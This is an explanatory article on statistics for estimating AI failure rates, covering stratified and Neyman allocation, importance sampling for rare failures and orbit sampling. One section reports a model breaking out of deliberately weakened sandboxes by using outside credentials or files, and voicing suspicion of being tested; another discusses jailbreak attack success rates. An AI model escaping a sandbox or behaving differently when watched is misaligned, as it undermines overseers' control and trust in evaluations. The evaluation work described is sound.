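Chen and colleagues describe a 1993 result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos on how to allocate tests when this cost is what matters. If no test fails, the best allocation gives each class tests in proportion to its use multiplied by its cost of failure. With 95 tests, the shop would run 10 on tracking, 30 on addresses, 30 on returns and 25 on disputes. Apart from tracking, that is fairly close to an even split, so with costs like these, someone who samples evenly out of concern for rare but costly failures may end up near the best allocation.

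The cost estimates are the weak point. Disputes account for $1.25 of the $1.62, so if a mishandled dispute costs $100, the total rises to $2.87. The result therefore depends as much on somebody's guess as on the assistant's performance. Costs also vary within a behaviour, since a dispute may be over $5 or $5,000, and some harms have no agreed price. A tester can avoid pricing harms by reporting a separate use-weighted rate for each level of severity. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, leave severity out of their analysis but note that the same analysis could be applied to each level.

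### The dispute in software testing

Software engineers debated a version of this question decades before language models. In *partition testing*, the tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and takes at least one test from each. In *random testing*, the tester draws from all the inputs together, often according to how frequently each occurs in use (the operational profile). One textbook of the late 1970s called random testing probably the poorest method, while another recommended it for a program's final tests.

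Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two by simulation. They asked which method was more likely to find at least one failure with the same number of tests. If a program fails on a share θ of random inputs, n random tests find a failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

If class i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, partition testing finds one with probability

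1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

Hamlet and Taylor report that the simulations had 25 or 50 classes, with one test in each. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing. On average, 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests, so random testing could find failures with less effort if dividing up the inputs took much work.

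Hamlet and Taylor varied these settings and found random testing at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every case. Duran and Ntafos had chosen each class's share of use independently of its failure rate. When Hamlet and Taylor instead made the failure-prone classes rarer in use, the gap widened. In one setting, partition testing found a failure 71% of the time, against 48% for random testing. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage by putting more tests where failures are likely. Making the inputs within each class behave alike, which most testers had aimed for, helped little.

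Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used algebra instead of simulation to show that partition testing can be better than, equal to or worse than random testing. Chen and colleagues restate one of the paper's results, that partition testing is never worse if the classes are all the same size and receive the same number of tests. They also describe a later generalisation to classes of any size, in which partition testing is sure to do at least as well as random testing, wherever the failures are, only if each class receives tests in proportion to its size. These results assume that the classes don't overlap and that every input is equally likely, so "size" means the number of distinct inputs, which for a language model would be the number of wordings.

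The same algebra holds when classes are weighted by their share of use. If tests are allocated in proportion to use, the chance that all n pass is the weighted *geometric* mean of the classes' pass rates, raised to the power n. If tests are drawn at random, the weighted *arithmetic* mean replaces the geometric mean, which is never larger. The table shows the results for 20 tests of the shop's original assistant and 20 of an assistant with the same four failure rates in reverse order, so that tracking fails half the time and disputes 1% of the time.

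| Plan for 20 tests | Chance of finding no failure, original assistant | Chance of finding no failure, reversed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from customers' requests | 35.1% | 0.13% |
| 10, 6, 3 and 1 tests, in proportion to use | 29.2% | 0.05% |
| Five tests per behaviour | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Sampling evenly across behaviours is by far the best plan when the rare behaviour fails more often and the worst when the common one does, so choosing it means guessing where the failures are. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends partition testing and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong.

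All these comparisons were about finding failures. Hamlet and Taylor's title refers to a different aim, estimating how reliable a program will be in use. They argue that this requires tests that resemble use, and that a clever choice of classes can't replace the millions of runs needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

Frankl and colleagues connected the two aims by asking how reliable a program is after its developers have repaired every failure that the tests found. In one example, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs in use. One large fault causes two-thirds of the failures, and five small faults cause the rest. Six tests drawn from the operational profile find at least one fault only 9% of the time. Six tests aimed at the individual faults, with a 50% chance of hitting each small fault and a 1% chance of hitting the large one, find at least one 97% of the time. But the aimed tests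 bring the failure rate down to 1% or less in only 4.1% of cases, against 5.8% for the operational tests, because they mostly remove faults that users seldom meet. On average, the aimed tests leave a slightly lower failure rate, 1.24% against 1.44%. The model assumes that testers notice every failure and that every repair works perfectly, which is optimistic for a language model because retraining to fix one behaviour can disturb another.

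*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict between finding failures and estimating their rate. It tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The model was wrong on about 11% of one set of 50,000 reviews. With 200 tests, simple random sampling found about 22 failures. Sampling from groups based on the model's confidence in its answers found 79, but generally gave less accurate estimates of the model's overall accuracy. Because the groups were based on confidence rather than on what a prompt asks, the experiment doesn't directly test even sampling across behaviours.

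### When two failure rates are comparable

Developers and journalists often compare failure rates from different test sets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines one common type, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. According to the paper, comparing these rates is meaningful if the tests measure comparable quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. Whether the quantities are comparable depends on the population of requests, the definition of success and the rules of the attack.

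A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The attack with the higher rate generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The other attack generated one response per request. If a single response succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better.

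Repeated attempts can distinguish two systems with the same single-try failure rate. Suppose one system fails 10% of the time on every request, and another always fails on a tenth of requests and never on the rest. Both fail on 10% of single tries. If each request is tried 49 times, the first system fails at least once on 99.4% of requests, while the second still fails on 10%.

Equal weights don't make a test valid either. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. One is a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the rules forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A high "failure" rate in that category mostly shows that the model answers acceptable questions.

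Errors in grading can create a difference where there is none. If a system truly fails at rate α, and the grader catches a share T of real failures and wrongly flags a share W of acceptable responses, the measured rate is on average

T × α + W × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's responses, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable responses, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable responses. They recommend checking the grader separately on each system.

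Failure rates must also use the same weights to be comparable. The original assistant's use-weighted 5.1% and the updated assistant's behaviour-weighted 11.5% therefore don't show that the update doubled the failures.

### Reading "3.1% of scenarios"

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the model was less inclined to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that it used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

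The 3.1% is the breakout rate in test scenarios where the sandbox had a weakness to exploit, not in customers' tasks. To estimate the rate in use, we would need to know how often real tasks include such a weakness. If one in 1,000 did, and the model behaved as it did in the test, the rate would be 31 in a million. The model might behave differently in use, since its outputs included suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. The 3.1% also isn't a behaviour-weighted rate unless each kind of weakness had the same number of scenarios, and it doesn't reflect how much harm each breakout could do.

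The rate is more useful for comparing models, provided that they faced the same scenarios under the same conditions. The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. But establishing the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would require about 62,000 scenarios per model if each model had a separate random sample. Comparisons with rates from monitoring would be even less reliable. Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions by an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure has a different denominator and covers different actions, so it can't show that the earlier model was safer.

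### Which rate to use

| Purpose | Suitable rate |
|---|---|
| Forecasting how many failures users will meet | Use-weighted |
| Forecasting the cost or harm of those failures | Weighted by use and severity |
| Summarising how well a system meets a list of requirements | Behaviour-weighted, with each behaviour's own rate beside it |
| Comparing systems before any usage data exist | Behaviour-weighted, with the same partition and tests for all |
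| Running a system once on every text in a fixed archive | Wording-weighted |
| Judging what a determined attacker could do | The highest rate for any single behaviour |

A tester who only wants to find and fix failures doesn't need an overall rate and should put most of the tests wherever failures seem likely. The use-weighted rate is a reason not to release the shop's update, since more customers would meet a failure. But at the costs assumed earlier, the update lowers the expected cost per request from $1.62 to $1.15, because it adds cheap tracking errors but prevents expensive failures. If the shop trusts those cost figures, it should release the update.

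## Drawing and reweighting a sample when the behaviours are known

Suppose the shop estimates its assistant's failure rate from 400 tests. If it draws the customer requests at random, it should expect about 20 disputed charges but could easily get 14 or 26. That variation matters because disputes account for half of the use-weighted rate. In *stratified sampling*, the tester removes this variation by deciding in advance how many tests each group, or *stratum*, gets. Here the strata are the four behaviours.

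The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each behaviour a weight W: its share of use for the use-weighted rate, or an equal share for the behaviour-weighted rate.
2. Decide how many tests, n, each behaviour gets.
3. Draw that many test cases at random within each behaviour, run them, and calculate p̂, the share that failed.
4. Multiply each p̂ by its behaviour's weight and add up the results.

Writing h for the behaviour, the estimate is

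F̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

Over many repeated samples, each p̂ averages out to the behaviour's true failure rate p, so F̂ averages out to the true overall rate. This holds however unevenly the tester shares out the tests, as long as every behaviour gets at least one. The split affects only the precision. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(F̂) = Σ Wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ

Here σ² is the variance of a single result within the behaviour. For a pass-or-fail test it equals p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the system fails half the time and falls to zero when it always passes or always fails. Because p is unknown, testers use the estimate p̂ instead.

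The formula allows the same test case to be drawn more than once. If the tester draws without repeats from a list of N cases, each term is multiplied by about 1 − n/N, which reaches zero once the whole list has been run. The figures below use the simpler formula, which allows repeats.

### Sharing out 400 tests

*Equal allocation* gives each behaviour 100 tests. *Proportional allocation* follows the shares of use, which gives 200, 120, 60 and 20. *Neyman allocation* makes n proportional to Wσ, so a behaviour gets more tests if it has a larger weight or its results vary more. One more test in a behaviour lowers the variance by roughly W²σ²/n². If this reduction were larger in one behaviour than in another, moving a test from the second to the first would lower the total variance. The best split therefore makes the reduction equal across behaviours, which happens when n is proportional to Wσ.

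The table gives the standard errors in percentage points. The true rates are 5.1% and 15.75%.

| Plan | Tests on tracking, addresses, returns, disputes | Use-weighted rate | Behaviour-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of requests | Left to chance | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Proportional | 200, 120, 60, 20 | 0.96 | 3.0 |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Neyman, for the use-weighted rate | 123, 104, 111, 62 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
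| Neyman, for the behaviour-weighted rate | 38, 54, 116, 192 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

Under Neyman allocation, 400 tests estimate the use-weighted rate about as precisely as 740 random draws. Equal allocation is nearly as precise, but only because the shop's rare behaviours happen to fail most often. If the failure rates were in the reverse order, so that tracking failed half the time, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points for equal allocation, 2.3 for simple random sampling and 2.0 for proportional allocation.

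Proportional allocation is the cautious choice. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, restate the classical result that, with large strata, proportional allocation never has higher variance than simple random sampling. It reduces the variance by Σ Wₕ(pₕ − F)² / n, which is zero if every behaviour has the same failure rate and grows as the rates spread out. In the shop, 87% of the reduction comes from disputed charges.

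The guarantee depends on allocating tests in proportion to the weights used in the rate the tester wants. The behaviour-weighted rate gives every behaviour equal weight, so equal allocation is the cautious choice for estimating it. Allocating tests by share of use instead doubles the standard error to 3.0 points, because a quarter of the estimate then depends on 20 tests of disputed charges.

### Getting several rates from one sample

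Suppose the shop runs 100 tests on each behaviour and finds 1, 2, 10 and 50 failures. The plain share of failures, 63 out of 400, estimates the behaviour-weighted rate. To estimate the use-weighted rate from the same tests, the shop gives each test a new weight, which is its behaviour's share of use divided by its share of the sample. A tracking test counts as 0.50/0.25 = 2 tests, an address test as 1.2, a return as 0.6 and a dispute as 0.2:

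(1 × 2 + 2 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.2) / 400 = 5.1%

If returns double after Christmas, the shop can calculate a new rate without running any more tests. Hait did this with the MMLU results described earlier, and the leading model's margin over the second-best model stayed between 9.8 and 10.7 points under all three sets of weights.

Reweighting works only if the tests within each behaviour resemble the requests the new rate is meant to cover. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this assumption for its deployment-weighted scores, allowing the mix of cases to change but not the results for a given kind of case. If the returns after Christmas are mostly gifts without receipts, and the shop's tests included none, giving returns more weight won't make up for the missing cases.

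Testers can also use weights to correct an unbalanced sample. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles and dropped the rewrites that failed a check. Because the chance of passing the check varied with difficulty, the remaining set could contain too many easy questions. The paper sorted the original questions into ten strata by how well a group of models did on them, then weighted each stratum by its share of the original benchmark. This is called *post-stratification* because the weighting comes after the sampling.

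Correcting a skewed sample requires some record of how cases entered it. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that AI evaluators should use *probability samples*, in which every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. To show the risk of using other samples, the paper simulated one in which responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the rest. The resulting bias was about as large as in a typical online opt-in survey. If the shop's log kept failures at twice the rate of successes, a true failure rate of 5.1% would look like 9.7%, and no one could detect the error from the sample alone.

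Even with a proper sample, reweighting can be costly. A common measure of the cost is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

If all the weights are equal, the effective size is the number of tests. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives an equivalent form, n / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The effective size is about 274 when the shop reweights its even sample to match use, and 200 when it reweights a sample drawn in proportion to use so that behaviours count equally.

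These figures are only a rough warning, because they don't take the test results into account. By the variance formula, the even sample is about as precise as 700 random draws from use, because its heaviest weights fall on order tracking, where results hardly vary. The proportional sample is only about as precise as 104 evenly spread tests, because its heaviest weights fall on disputes, where results vary more.

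The effective sample size falls much further when one test represents a large share of use. With 1,000 behaviours, one test on each, and one behaviour that makes up half of all use, it is four. The loss is usually smaller in real evaluations. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweights test questions to compare models fairly when their accuracy differs. Over 120 comparisons, it reports a median effective sample size of 90% of the actual number of questions, and 14% in the worst case.

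### Neyman allocation when nobody knows the spread

Neyman allocation requires σ for each behaviour, but knowing σ in advance would make the test largely unnecessary. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that the sizes of the strata are usually known beforehand, while their variances have to be learned from the same results that go into the estimate. The usual solution is to run a few pilot tests on every behaviour, estimate σ from them, and allocate the remaining tests accordingly.

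Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, did this for Chinese-language models with a benchmark of 207,843 items. For each model, they first run 5% of the items in every stratum to measure how much the results vary (σ). They then set each stratum's sample size n in proportion to Wσ/√c, where W is the stratum's weight and c is the cost of one test. A stratum whose tests cost four times as much as those in an otherwise similar stratum therefore gets half as many. Sampling in a stratum stops once its confidence interval is narrow enough. They estimate that this cut the cost of evaluating 304 models from $69,000 to $20,700.

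To check the shortcut, they ran 50 of the models on the full set. The rankings from the sample and the full set had a correlation of 0.96. That supports using the sample to rank models, though it doesn't show how far off any individual score was. The choice of weights mattered far more than the sampling. Under three weightings, which favoured general, professional or reasoning tasks, a model's best and worst ranks were 11.4 places apart on average. On the full set, the gap was still 10.8 places.

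Smaller pilots give less reliable estimates of σ. An assistant that fails on 2% of address changes has an 82% chance of passing ten pilot tests in a row. The estimated σ would be zero, and the allocation rule would give address changes no more tests. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which also uses ten pilot items per stratum, avoids this by adding half a success and half a failure to each stratum's counts. Ten passes then give an estimated failure rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, and an estimated σ of 0.21. The true σ is 0.14, so address changes get somewhat more tests than they need, which is safer than getting too few.

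Corrections like this don't work for every small pilot. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Cai and Rafi showing that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less precise than an even split.

A pilot can also bias the estimate if the tester averages all the results in each behaviour, pilot included. If the pilot happens to find few failures, the behaviour gets few further tests, so the pilot results make up a large share of the average. If it happens to find many, the behaviour gets many more tests, and the pilot results make up a smaller share. The estimated failure rate will therefore be too low on average for behaviours that fail less than half the time.

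Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the resulting errors on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, where people had judged whether the evidence supported each answer. Averaging the pilot and later results together led to biases of up to 1.8 percentage points. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. An unbiased method counts the pilot results only for the items in the pilot and uses the later tests to estimate the remainder, but it wastes information. Even when the pilot had no influence on the allocation, this method raised the mean squared error by about 19%.

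### Strata based on predicted failure

If the aim is only to estimate one overall rate precisely, the best strata group together cases with a similar chance of failure, even if those cases test different behaviours. Fogliato and colleagues used an image classifier's stated confidence to predict whether it had labelled each picture correctly, then used k-means to divide the predictions into ten strata. On one set of small photographs, this cut the mean squared error to about a tenth of that from simple random sampling. On a set of frames from a simulated maze, it made no difference, because the predictions were a poor guide to which labels were right.

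Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation within such strata. Neyman allocation sometimes did better, but it could do worse than not stratifying when the predicted spreads were wrong.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted the method to language models. A smaller, cheaper model answers every question ten times, and questions on which its answers disagree more go into higher strata. The tester then grades the larger model on a few questions from each stratum. On a cleaned version of MMLU, the mean squared error compared with simple random sampling was:

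| Allocation across the five strata | Error relative to simple random sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Neyman, with spreads guessed from the smaller model | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true spreads | 82.8% |

Differences of a few points are probably noise. For example, with 100 graded answers, the guessed spreads appeared to do better than the true ones, 80.7% against 85.7%. Across four benchmarks, the method matched the precision of simple random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer graded answers. This reduction is useful if an expert must grade each answer, but it is much smaller than tenfold.

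Liu, Zou and colleagues tested how far automatic scores can replace human judgement, and their results favour proportional allocation over Neyman allocation. They took responses that already had both human grades and automatic scores, and split the scores into ten bins. They then simulated a tester who sees the human grades for only a random sample from each bin, in proportion to its size. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on three sets of human preferences. When they used the automatic judge's own uncertainty to approximate Neyman allocation, the effect across the 19 question-answering systems ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the judge gave nearly perfect scores to a group of answers that people accepted only 77% of the time, so the allocation rule cut that group from 25 human labels to five.

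Testers can also use automatic scores in the estimate itself. The tester averages the machine's scores over every case, then corrects that average by adding the average difference between human and machine scores in the sample. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) show in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* that good strata for this estimator group cases on which the machine makes similar errors. If the machine overrates long essays and underrates short ones, for example, it is useful to divide them by length. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that once they had ten bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1% to 5%.

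A tester who wants a rate for each behaviour can still use scores by dividing each behaviour into score bins, but each bin may then get very few tests. In one of Liu and Zou's datasets, ten bins in each of four task groups made 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata got only two labels each, and five bins per group worked better.

### Behaviours with no failures

If a behaviour passes all its tests, p̂ is zero and so is its estimated variance. Taken literally, this would mean that 50 passes prove the behaviour never fails. To get an honest upper limit, the tester can ask which failure rates would make a clean result too surprising. A system with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

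p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 tests, the bound is 5.8%. For n tests, it is approximately 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, so 50 rewordings of one prompt would support a weaker conclusion.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to public sets of harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%. With 2,100 requests, the bound is 0.14%. A model that complied with one harmful request in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful replies on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such requests. It would take about 3,000 requests to reduce that chance below 5%.

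These bounds are a particular problem when a tester samples evenly across many behaviours. With 1,000 tests and 20 behaviours, each behaviour gets 50 tests. If all 1,000 tests pass, the tester can be 95% confident that any one behaviour fails less than 5.8% of the time. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, the tester has to raise the limit to about 11% for each.

The bound on the overall rate is much tighter, but it depends on how the tests were divided among the behaviours. It is roughly three times the largest value of W/n for any behaviour, because in the worst case consistent with no observed failures, all the undetected failures are in the behaviour where each test represents the most weight. If 400 tests of the shop's assistant all passed, the bound on the use-weighted rate would be about 0.75% under proportional allocation and 1.5% under equal allocation, where only 100 tests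 cover half of all use.

### Failures too rare for plain sampling

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 prompts, and the tester wants a standard error of a tenth of that rate. For small p, the number of random draws needed is about 1/(p × r²), where r is the relative error:

1 / (0.00001 × 0.1²) = 10,000,000

The tester has to see about 100 failures. This number stays about the same under equal or proportional allocation if every behaviour fails so rarely.

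Failures often cluster, which can help the tester. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran safety prompts three times on each of several models. It found no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while some prompts failed every time. A tester who can find out where failures cluster can use *importance sampling*. The tester draws prompts from a distribution Q that favours likely failures, instead of the distribution P that defines the target rate, and multiplies each failure on a prompt x by P(x)/Q(x) to correct for this. The estimate is still right on average, provided that Q gives every prompt that might fail some chance of being drawn.

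Suppose 90% of the failures in the example above occur in 1% of the prompts, say those that mention one particular number, and the tester takes half the tests from that 1%. A failure there counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure anywhere else counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The tester now needs about 2.2 million tests instead of ten million. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the few failures outside the 1%, because each counts about a hundred times as much as a failure inside it. If all the failures were inside the 1%, 200,000 tests would be enough.

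Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this on school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999%). They turned each problem into a template with blanks for names and numbers, which gave roughly 100,000 versions of the problem. Three fairly small models answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

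The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. In another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures came from versions where the ratio of sugar to water had one part water, which led the model to convert cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

They used the *cross-entropy method* to find such patterns automatically. The method begins by choosing every name and number with equal probability and running a batch of problems. It then raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures, runs another batch from the new distribution, and repeats this ten times. Finally, it mixes the result with the original even distribution, which makes up 10% to 50% of the final mix. At 10%, no failure can count as more than ten, which prevents one unexpected failure from dominating the estimate.

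In most settings, even sampling needed between one and 17 times as many tests as this method to reach the same precision. The ratio was highest, at 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where it kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. On a template where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and its errors were spread out, the method saved few or no tests. The method also distinguished between models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, Qwen's failure rate was 0.061% and gpt-oss's was 0.025%.

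Those rates are still well above one in 100,000. Kim and colleagues left out cases in which a model failed too rarely to give a reliable estimate. For a model with no failures in a million tests, they could report only an upper bound of 5.3 in a million at 99% confidence. The search can't improve until it happens to find a failure, so it may not help where failures are rarest.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples, so it estimated zero. The paper's alternative searches the model's internal activations and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one in ten of the remaining cases gets past each of eight thresholds on the way to failure, the overall probability is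 one in 100 million, but the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than a tenth. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Parulekar and Liu tested it only on models with one to four layers.

Two related methods estimate how often a given prompt produces a rare reply, but they don't show which prompts to test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and spends more of the budget on partly written replies that seem likely to end in failure.

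Importance sampling over prompts doesn't spread tests evenly, although the rate it estimates still counts every version of a problem equally. With a 10% share for the even distribution, only about 100,000 of a million tests are spread evenly, and the rest are concentrated around failures the search has already found. The sample is then a poor guide to how the system does on any other kind of prompt, and reweighting it to a different target can produce very large weights. It's also tailored to one model, since a number that makes Gemini fail may not make Qwen fail. Spreading more of the tests evenly reduces these problems but makes the estimate less precise. In Gemini's best case, raising the even share from 10% to 50% cut the saving from 156 times to 83.

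## Even sampling under an exact symmetry

In a stratified sample, the tester draws test cases from each behaviour separately. This is difficult when an exact symmetry defines the behaviours, because the rewritings can produce millions of prompts in thousands of orbits that nobody has listed. The tester could draw prompts at random from the whole collection, but this favours some orbits over others.

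### Large orbits come up more often

Suppose we give an AI three premises, each marked true or false, and ask whether most of them are true. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such prompts, which we can write as FFF, TFF and so on. The order of the premises doesn't affect the correct answer, so the six ways to reorder them form an exact symmetry. Reordering never changes the number of true premises, and it can turn a prompt into any other prompt with the same number. There are therefore four orbits, one for each number of true premises from 0 to 3, and we will treat each orbit as a behaviour.

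| Orbit | Prompts | Reorderings that leave a prompt unchanged | Chance if prompts are equally likely | Chance if orbits are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false | FFF | 6 | 12.5% | 25% |
| One true | TFF, FTF, FFT | 2 | 37.5% | 25% |
| Two true | TTF, TFT, FTT | 2 | 37.5% | 25% |
| All true | TTT | 6 | 12.5% | 25% |

If an assistant fails only when every premise is false, its failure rate is 12.5% when prompts count equally and 25% when orbits do.

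The size of an orbit depends on the *stabiliser* of its prompts, which is the set of rewritings that leave a given prompt unchanged. If G is the group, Gₓ is the stabiliser of prompt x, and vertical bars mean "the number of", then

|orbit of x| = |G| / |Gₓ|

The stabiliser of TFF has two members, doing nothing and swapping the two false premises, so the orbit of TFF has 6/2 = 3 prompts. The division works because two reorderings turn TFF into the same prompt only if doing one and then undoing the other leaves TFF unchanged, so each prompt in the orbit results from exactly two of the six reorderings. More symmetrical prompts have smaller orbits, so a random draw lands in those orbits less often.

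The bias grows quickly with the number of premises. With 20 premises there are 1,048,576 prompts but only 21 orbits. The five orbits with eight to twelve true premises contain 74% of the prompts, while the "all false" orbit contains a single prompt, which has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a random sample of 1,000. The symmetry doesn't determine whether "all false" should get as much weight as the 184,756 prompts with ten true premises.

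Equal weights also change what a typical prompt looks like. Diaconis, Lin and Ram (2025), in *A curiously slowly mixing Markov chain*, point out that neighbouring entries in a true-or-false list differ a third of the time on average when all orbits are equally likely, compared with half the time when all lists are equally likely. An even sample therefore has more long runs of the same value. The paper also gives a simple way to produce an even sample, by picking a probability p at random between 0 and 1 and then making each premise true with probability p. Most groups have no such shortcut, so testers need more general methods.

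### Counting orbits with Burnside's lemma

It helps to know how many orbits there are before sampling them. *Burnside's lemma* gives this number without requiring a list of the orbits. The number of orbits equals the number of prompts a rewriting leaves unchanged, averaged over all the rewritings in the group.

In the example, doing nothing leaves all eight prompts unchanged. Each of the three swaps leaves four unchanged, because the two swapped premises must match and the other can be either true or false. Each of the two rotations, which move every premise along by one or two places, leaves only FFF and TTT unchanged. The number of orbits is

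(8 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 6 = 24 / 6 = 4

This works because we can count the pairs made up of a prompt and a rewriting that leaves it unchanged in two ways. The sum above counts them one rewriting at a time and gives 24. We can also count them one orbit at a time. Each orbit contributes its size multiplied by the size of the stabiliser. This product always equals the size of the group, which is six here, so 24 pairs require four orbits. Burnside popularised the lemma but didn't discover it. Goldberg and Jerrum (1998), in *The "Burnside process" converges slowly*, credit Cauchy and Frobenius.

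For large groups, the sum can be impractical to calculate. Diaconis and Zhong (2025), in *Counting the number of group orbits by marrying the Burnside process with importance sampling*, note that exact counting is #P-complete for many natural problems, which means it is as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm.

### Canonical representatives

If the tester can list the orbits, the easiest method is to pick one prompt from each as its *canonical representative*. The rule for picking it must give the same result from any starting prompt in the orbit. For the premises, the rule can put the true ones first, which gives FFF, TFF, TTF and TTT. The tester picks one of these four at random and then applies a random reordering. From TTF, the six reorderings produce TTF, TFT and FTT twice each, so every prompt in the orbit is equally likely.

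Canonical forms can also be used to find reorderings of the same question in an existing test set. Two prompts are in the same orbit exactly when their canonical forms match, so a program can put every prompt into canonical form and look for duplicates.

Sorting is enough for premises, but other symmetries need more work. *Generating and Sampling Orbits for Lifted Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Millstein and Van den Broeck, 2019) studies networks of true-or-false variables where only some ways of exchanging variables preserve the network. Its method turns each assignment of values into a coloured graph and uses existing graph software to find the graph's canonical form.

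To list the orbits, their program starts with every variable false, makes one variable true at a time, and discards any result whose canonical form it has already seen. In our example, it would go from FFF to TFF, discard FTF and FFT as duplicates, and continue to TTF and TTT. The number of canonical forms it calculates is at most the number of variables times the number of orbits. This is far smaller than the number of assignments if there are few orbits, but Holtzen and colleagues warn that some highly symmetrical problems still have too many orbits.

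### Rejection sampling

A tester who can't list the orbits can draw prompts uniformly and keep each one with probability 1 divided by the size of its orbit. The tester always keeps FFF and TTT, and keeps each of the other six prompts a third of the time. The kept prompts from each orbit then make up one-eighth of the original draws, and half of all draws are kept.

In general, the share of draws kept is the number of orbits divided by the number of prompts. With 20 premises, that is 21 in 1,048,576, or about one in 50,000. If the smallest orbit is large, the tester can multiply every acceptance probability by that orbit's size, which keeps more draws and still samples the orbits evenly.

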